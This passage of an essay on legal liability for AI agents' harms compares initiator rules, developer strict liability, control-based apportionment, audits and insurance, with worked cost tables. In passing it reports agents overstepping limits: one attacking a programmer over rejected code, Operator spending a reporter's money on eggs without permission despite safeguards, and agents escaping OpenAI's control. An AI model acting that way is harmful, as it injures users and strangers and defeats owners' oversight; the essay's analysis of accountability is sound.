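This is a good reason to ask users to choose their tools carefully, but a weaker reason to hold them responsible for everything, because people can accept a service without being able to judge it. Burgess concedes that people often agree to terms "with only half a thought", that looking for one human culprit is too simple for such systems, and that proof of negligence might shift the blame. These concessions make the initiator rule a default that evidence can override.

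The dog comparison has a similar weakness. Many American states make a dog's owner pay for a bite even if the owner was careful. But an AI company often runs the agent's model on its own servers and may change its behavior every few weeks, while a breeder has no such control over a dog it has sold.

### A $60 check and a $5 gate

Even as a default, the initiator rule can put the cost on someone who has no sensible way to reduce it. In a hypothetical example, each run of an agent has a 2% chance of causing a $10,000 loss, so the expected loss is $200 a run. The user can check the work for $60 a run, which lowers the chance to 1.5%. The developer can instead build a confirmation gate, which makes the agent stop and ask before a risky step. The gate costs $5 a run and lowers the chance to 0.2%.

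| Precaution | Cost per run | Expected loss afterwards | Reduction in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200 | $0 |
| User's check | $60 | $150 | $50 |
| Developer's gate | $5 | $20 | $180 |

If the user alone is liable, the user won't check, because checking would cost $60 and save only $50. Under Learned Hand's formula, skipping the check isn't negligent either. The developer isn't liable for anything, so it has no direct reason to spend $5, and the rule prevents none of the loss.

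Contracts could fix this if everyone knew the numbers. A user who bears the loss would gain $180 a run from the gate and should be willing to pay nearly that much for it. The developer could add the gate and charge $20 more, and both would be better off. The developer could also promise to cover the losses, charge for that promise, and then build the gate to save money. A bank that buys agents for ten thousand employees might well get such terms.

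An ordinary customer probably won't. The developer may know that the chance is 2%, but the customer doesn't, and can't easily tell a good gate from a useless one. Most customers also have to accept standard terms, which tend to shift the cost onto them. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, the user indemnifies the company. And if the loss falls on a stranger, a user with little money has little reason to pay for safety. Someone with only $200 to lose expects to lose $4 a run without the gate and 40 cents with it, so the gate is worth $3.60 to them, which is less than it costs.

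The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risks, has drafted a model law that would void contracts that force others to indemnify a developer of the most advanced models. It would also bar liability waivers and forced arbitration.

The developer would have a financial reason to build the gate even if it were liable for only 3% of each loss. The gate would save it 3% of $180, or $5.40, which is more than the $5 the gate costs. Real numbers are less neat, but when a precaution is very cheap, even a small share of the liability can be enough to give the developer a reason to take it.

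### Making the developer pay

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who warned that agents could do things for which nobody is liable, would put much more than 3% on the developer. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares building advanced AI with blasting rock or keeping a pet tiger. If rubble hits you or the tiger bites off your hand, whoever did the blasting or owns the tiger has to pay, even if they took every reasonable precaution. American law calls such activities "abnormally dangerous", which means they are uncommon and can cause great harm even when people are careful.

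Weil's case rests on the limits of negligence claims. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* points out that a victim has to identify a reasonable step that the company failed to take and that would have prevented the injury, which is hard for an outsider to do. An article from the Institute for Law & AI adds that courts ask only narrow questions about care. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the driver needed a heavy SUV, even though the extra weight makes a crash worse for everyone else. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether an AI company had used the established safety techniques, but not whether anyone should have built that kind of system yet. A developer that has to pay for all the harm its system causes must also consider whether to build it yet.

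The comparison with tigers fits the training of the most advanced models, which only a few companies do. It is a rather poor fit for an agent that sends invoices, because such agents are common and most of their mistakes are small.

Gilrein (2026), testifying for the trade group TechNet, told Rhode Island legislators that liability regardless of care "removes the incentive for investment in safety measures". That is mostly wrong, because a developer that always pays for the loss still saves $180 by spending $5 on the gate. Gilrein's worry about open-source work is stronger, since a volunteer who gives a model away can't raise its price to cover accidents.

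Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* makes the broader economic objection to liability. Software companies have long been hard to sue, partly because most liability law concerns physical harm and partly because nobody has settled what counts as careful programming. The article argues that this freedom helped make software the main source of American growth for two decades, and that liability could bring that growth to "a dramatic halt". This risk is real and is a reason to choose which harms liability should cover, but it doesn't show that the person harmed should bear the loss.

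The most serious difficulty is that a user who could easily take a precaution, like the letting agency with its addresses, may not bother if the developer always pays. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), the bill Gilrein opposed, addresses this by making the developer liable, however careful it was, only where neither the user nor a company that modified the system was at fault. The bill also excludes defamation, so it would not have helped Shambaugh.

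Others accept developer liability but think Weil expects too much of it. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators have proper rules. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replied that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that companies create risks for other people. The two sides disagree less about office agents than about catastrophes, since a court can at least award damages for a deleted database.

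### Splitting the loss by control

A court could instead look at the harmful step and ask who had control over it. Yao's questions about the interaction log are one way to do this. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose another. An investigator draws a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved, showing who influenced what, and examines three observable features of each AI system: the goals it pursued, what it could predict about the results, and the safeguards built into it. These stand in for intention, foresight and care, which software doesn't have. They are meant to help a court trace the human choices behind them and divide the blame among developers, fine-tuners (companies that train an existing model further), deployers and users.

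In one of their examples, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent starts several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user didn't ask for any copying, and the developer knew nothing about the report. A graph could at least show whether the developer had trained the agent to collect data aggressively, or whether a deployer had removed a limit on copying.

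Dividing responsibility by who had control seems the fairest approach in principle, but it is expensive. Each company will hire experts to show that someone else had control, and nobody knows each party's share until the case ends. The analysis can also create a moral crumple zone, where the blame falls on a person who had limited control. Mukherjee and Chang use the example of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided that they had no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment.

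Once a court has set the shares, it still has to decide what happens if someone can't pay. In a second hypothetical case, an agent causes a $300,000 loss. The court assigns 20% ($60,000) to the initiator, 30% ($90,000) to the deployer and 50% ($150,000) to the developer, but the initiator has only $30,000.

| Rule | Initiator pays | Deployer pays | Developer pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
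| Strong initiator rule | $30,000 | $0 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Each pays only its own share | $30,000 | $90,000 | $150,000 | $270,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $30,000 | $101,250 | $168,750 | $300,000 |

The strong initiator rule leaves the victim with a tenth of the loss, even though two companies that could pay were mostly to blame. If each party pays only its own share, as Florida required of Tesla, the victim bears the $30,000 that the initiator doesn't have.

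Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $300,000 from the developer, which then has to pursue the others for their shares. The last row is based on the assumption that the two companies split the missing $30,000 in proportion to their blame, 30 to 50. In some places, whichever company the victim sued would have to cover the full $30,000.

Companies dislike this rule because a party with 1% of the blame may have to pay everyone's share, and many American states have restricted it for that reason. Its defenders can reply that somebody has to cover any share that goes unpaid, and that the victim did nothing wrong. That argument is more convincing when applied to a developer with 50% of the blame than to a small deployer with 5%.

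### What a reasonable agent would have

Yao would judge a developer's care by the features it built into the product. Under the proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard, an agent must stop for confirmation before any high-risk step, including a large financial commitment. It must also show how uncertain its advice is and where the advice came from, and check periodically that it is still working towards the user's goal. Whoever controls the records must keep them in a form that reveals tampering.

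The periodic checks could take several forms. Permissions might expire unless the user renews them, or the agent might have a limited number of tool calls before it has to report back. A separate program could compare the agent's work with the goal. An agent that writes about people could be required to verify its sources before stating a fact, which might have helped Shambaugh. Yao accepts that such checks are costly and imperfect, and asks only that they be proportionate to the risk.

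The main advantage is that a court can inspect these features without deciding whether a particular output was reasonable. For example, it can check whether Heyneman's agent had a gate for financial commitments. A developer can also find out in advance what it has to build, which is harder under a general duty to be careful.

But a feature can exist and achieve very little. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to approving everything, that statements of uncertainty may overwhelm them, and that nobody has tested the standard against real judgments. A developer could add a confirmation box to every trivial step, pass the inspection and leave its customers no safer. So a court would have to ask how often the confirmations stopped harmful steps and how often they interrupted harmless ones.

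The standard also leaves some losses uncompensated. In the first example, a developer that built the gate would have met the standard, but the run would still have a 0.2% chance of going wrong. If it did, a stranger who suffered a loss would get nothing from the developer unless some other rule applied.

Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes a policy that would go further and give companies immunity in return for outside audits and openness about their practices. Companies might then disclose more, since fear of lawsuits gives them good reason to keep quiet. However, the policy also protects a company when the audit misses something, which leaves the victim to bear the loss. The British immunity is easier to defend because it protects the person in the seat and keeps the company answerable to the regulator.

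### Who has to prove what the agent did

A claimant normally has to prove the facts, and loses if the evidence is missing. This works badly when the other side keeps all the records. For example, a customer might accuse an agent of sending $10,000 to a stranger without asking her, and the developer might answer that she clicked "approve". Only the developer's servers would show whether the approval box appeared. If that record is lost and the customer must prove her side, the developer benefits from having lost it.

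Besides drawing conclusions from missing logs, courts could penalise the destruction of evidence or shift the burden of proof, as Yao suggests. Any shift should cover only what the missing record would have shown. If the developer can't produce the record of whether the box appeared, the court should presume that it didn't, but the customer should still have to prove that she lost the money.

The burden should also fall on whoever holds the log. For an agent that runs on OpenAI's servers, that would be OpenAI. In Shambaugh's case, the operator had the closest thing to a complete record. If the operator argued that the agent had rewritten its own instructions, it would be fair to ask them for the old versions of the file. A missing record shouldn't count against a volunteer who wrote the free program and never received a log.

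A similar problem could arise under the British Act. A driver who claims immunity has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time, and usually that no deadline for her to take control had passed. The best evidence will be the car's data. The Act lets the government require companies to share data with public authorities and with private businesses such as insurers. Drivers aren't on the list of recipients, although it isn't exhaustive. The regulations should give her a right to the data.

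Keeping a full log of a personal agent's work would create a privacy risk, because the log would contain years of its owner's private messages. It would also be unfair to penalise a small firm for lacking a record that nobody had told it to keep. Before courts drew strong conclusions from a gap in a log, legislators would need to say what the log must contain and how long the holder must keep it.

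### What insurers cover

Insurance can separate who is responsible from whether the victim gets paid. If the initiator in the second example had a $300,000 policy, the victim would receive full compensation even under the strong initiator rule. Britain already uses insurance this way for cars by requiring every driver to be insured.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, similarly suggests that legislators require liability insurance for training and deploying advanced AI, and put part of any punitive damages into a fund for AI safety. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* summarises a later version, in which the required cover rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. No insurer could pay for a true catastrophe, so Weil wants courts to use punitive damages to make companies take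 that risk seriously beforehand.

An insurer might also solve part of the information problem that makes contracts fail. Because it sees thousands of runs, it can learn something the customer can't: the chance of a loss is 2% without a gate and 0.2% with one. It would then have to charge at least $200 a run for the agent without a gate and $20 for the agent with one. Yao similarly suggests lower premiums for agents with the safeguards in the Reasonable Agent standard.

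The usual objection to insurance is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when somebody else will pay. Insurers deal with it by making customers bear the first part of each loss and by refusing to cover reckless behaviour. A harder problem is that thousands of customers may use the same model. House fires in different towns are mostly independent, but one bad update could make every customer's agent go wrong at once.

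Insurers have begun to sell cover for AI, though it is often narrow. HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, introduced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026. The year before, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did at the outset. The policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but it probably wouldn't cover an expensive mistake by a chatbot that had always been wrong 5% of the time.

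Other insurers are moving to exclude harm from AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, issued optional clauses for use from January 2026 that remove harm caused by generative AI from general business liability cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to use their own exclusions. Berkley's would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. With such a clause, a recruitment agency's policy could cover a clerk's mistake in emailing the wrong 240 people but not the same mistake by an AI agent. Policies without these clauses may still pay. Under Yao's scheme, the claim might fall under product liability cover, professional liability cover or a special AI clause, depending on what the agent was doing when it went wrong.

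For small losses, even insurance may be too much trouble. Haykel describes how OpenAI's early agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite safeguards meant to prevent it. Nobody would sue over that amount. A no-fault fund, which Haykel calls the "net", could refund such losses without establishing who was to blame, much as workers' compensation covers workplace injuries. But if every developer paid the same levy, those that built effective safeguards would subsidise the rest.

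A fund could also belong to a single agent. Mukherjee and Chang mention a precedent from Roman slavery. A master could give an enslaved person a sum to manage, called a *peculium*. If the master had ordered a deal, the master owed the full amount. Otherwise, for business connected with the fund, the other party could recover only up to its value. If Heyneman's agent had held a visible fund of 1,000 francs, the businessman in Davos would have known how far he could rely on its promise. The same limit would be unfair to an injured stranger, who never chose to deal with the agent.

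In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) imagines agents that have their own digital wallets and use their reputations as collateral. Software would hold a customer's payment until the agent proved it had finished the job. This would protect the customer's payment, but the damage to an agent's reputation wouldn't cover the hospital bill of a stranger it had injured.

### Pomeranians and wolves

All these schemes assume that there is somebody to charge, sue or insure. Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center first ask whether such a party exists. They sort AI systems by "dangerousness" and by "domesticity", which means roughly how far a responsible person owns and controls the system (Harvard Gazette, *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, 2026). Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, traces the idea to medieval English law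 on dogs, foxes and wolves.

| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian, such as Air Canada's chatbot | Fox, such as a free model that thousands of people have modified |
| Higher risk | Pit bull, such as a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf, such as an ownerless agent that empties a crypto wallet |

One way to divide responsibility is to compare AI agents to animals. The owner of a "Pomeranian" agent corrects its mistakes and compensates anyone it harms. The owner of a "pit bull" is also liable, and the agent needs stricter regulation. The law mostly tolerates "foxes", although someone who released a malicious model or was extremely careless could still be liable. There may be no one to sue for harm caused by a "wolf".

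The scheme is useful because it matches regulation to danger, and an agent with access to money would count as more dangerous than one without. But its examples show how easily people can mistake an owned agent for a wild one. Weinstock told the Harvard Gazette that the agent that attacked a programmer over rejected code was a fox because it had no owner. That description matches the attack on Shambaugh, but the agent in that case had an operator who could have switched it off at any time. Farrar presents the attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf, but OpenAI had launched all of those agents.

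In both cases someone owned the agent, though Shambaugh didn't know who, and OpenAI had lost control of its agent. If a court treated either agent as ownerless, a company could reduce its liability by hiding or by letting its agents escape. Weinstock doesn't intend that, and says someone who makes an agent remains responsible for any agents it makes. The exception would be a future system with thousands of layers of agents, in which nobody could connect the harm to a person.

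The scheme's best suggestion is to restrict unidentified agents before they cause harm. A bank's website could refuse entry to any agent without a "collar" that identifies its owner, and a shop could let an agent without one browse but not buy. These restrictions would give operators a reason to identify themselves and would not require a new law. Weinstock also raises the possibility of giving ownerless systems a legal status like a company's, so that people could sue them. A lawsuit would do little for a victim unless the system had money or insurance.

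Weinstock also mentions strays, which are agents that somebody started and forgot. A stray still runs on a computer, and somebody is usually paying for it. If the owner can't be found any other way, the company hosting the agent can look up whose card it charges each month.
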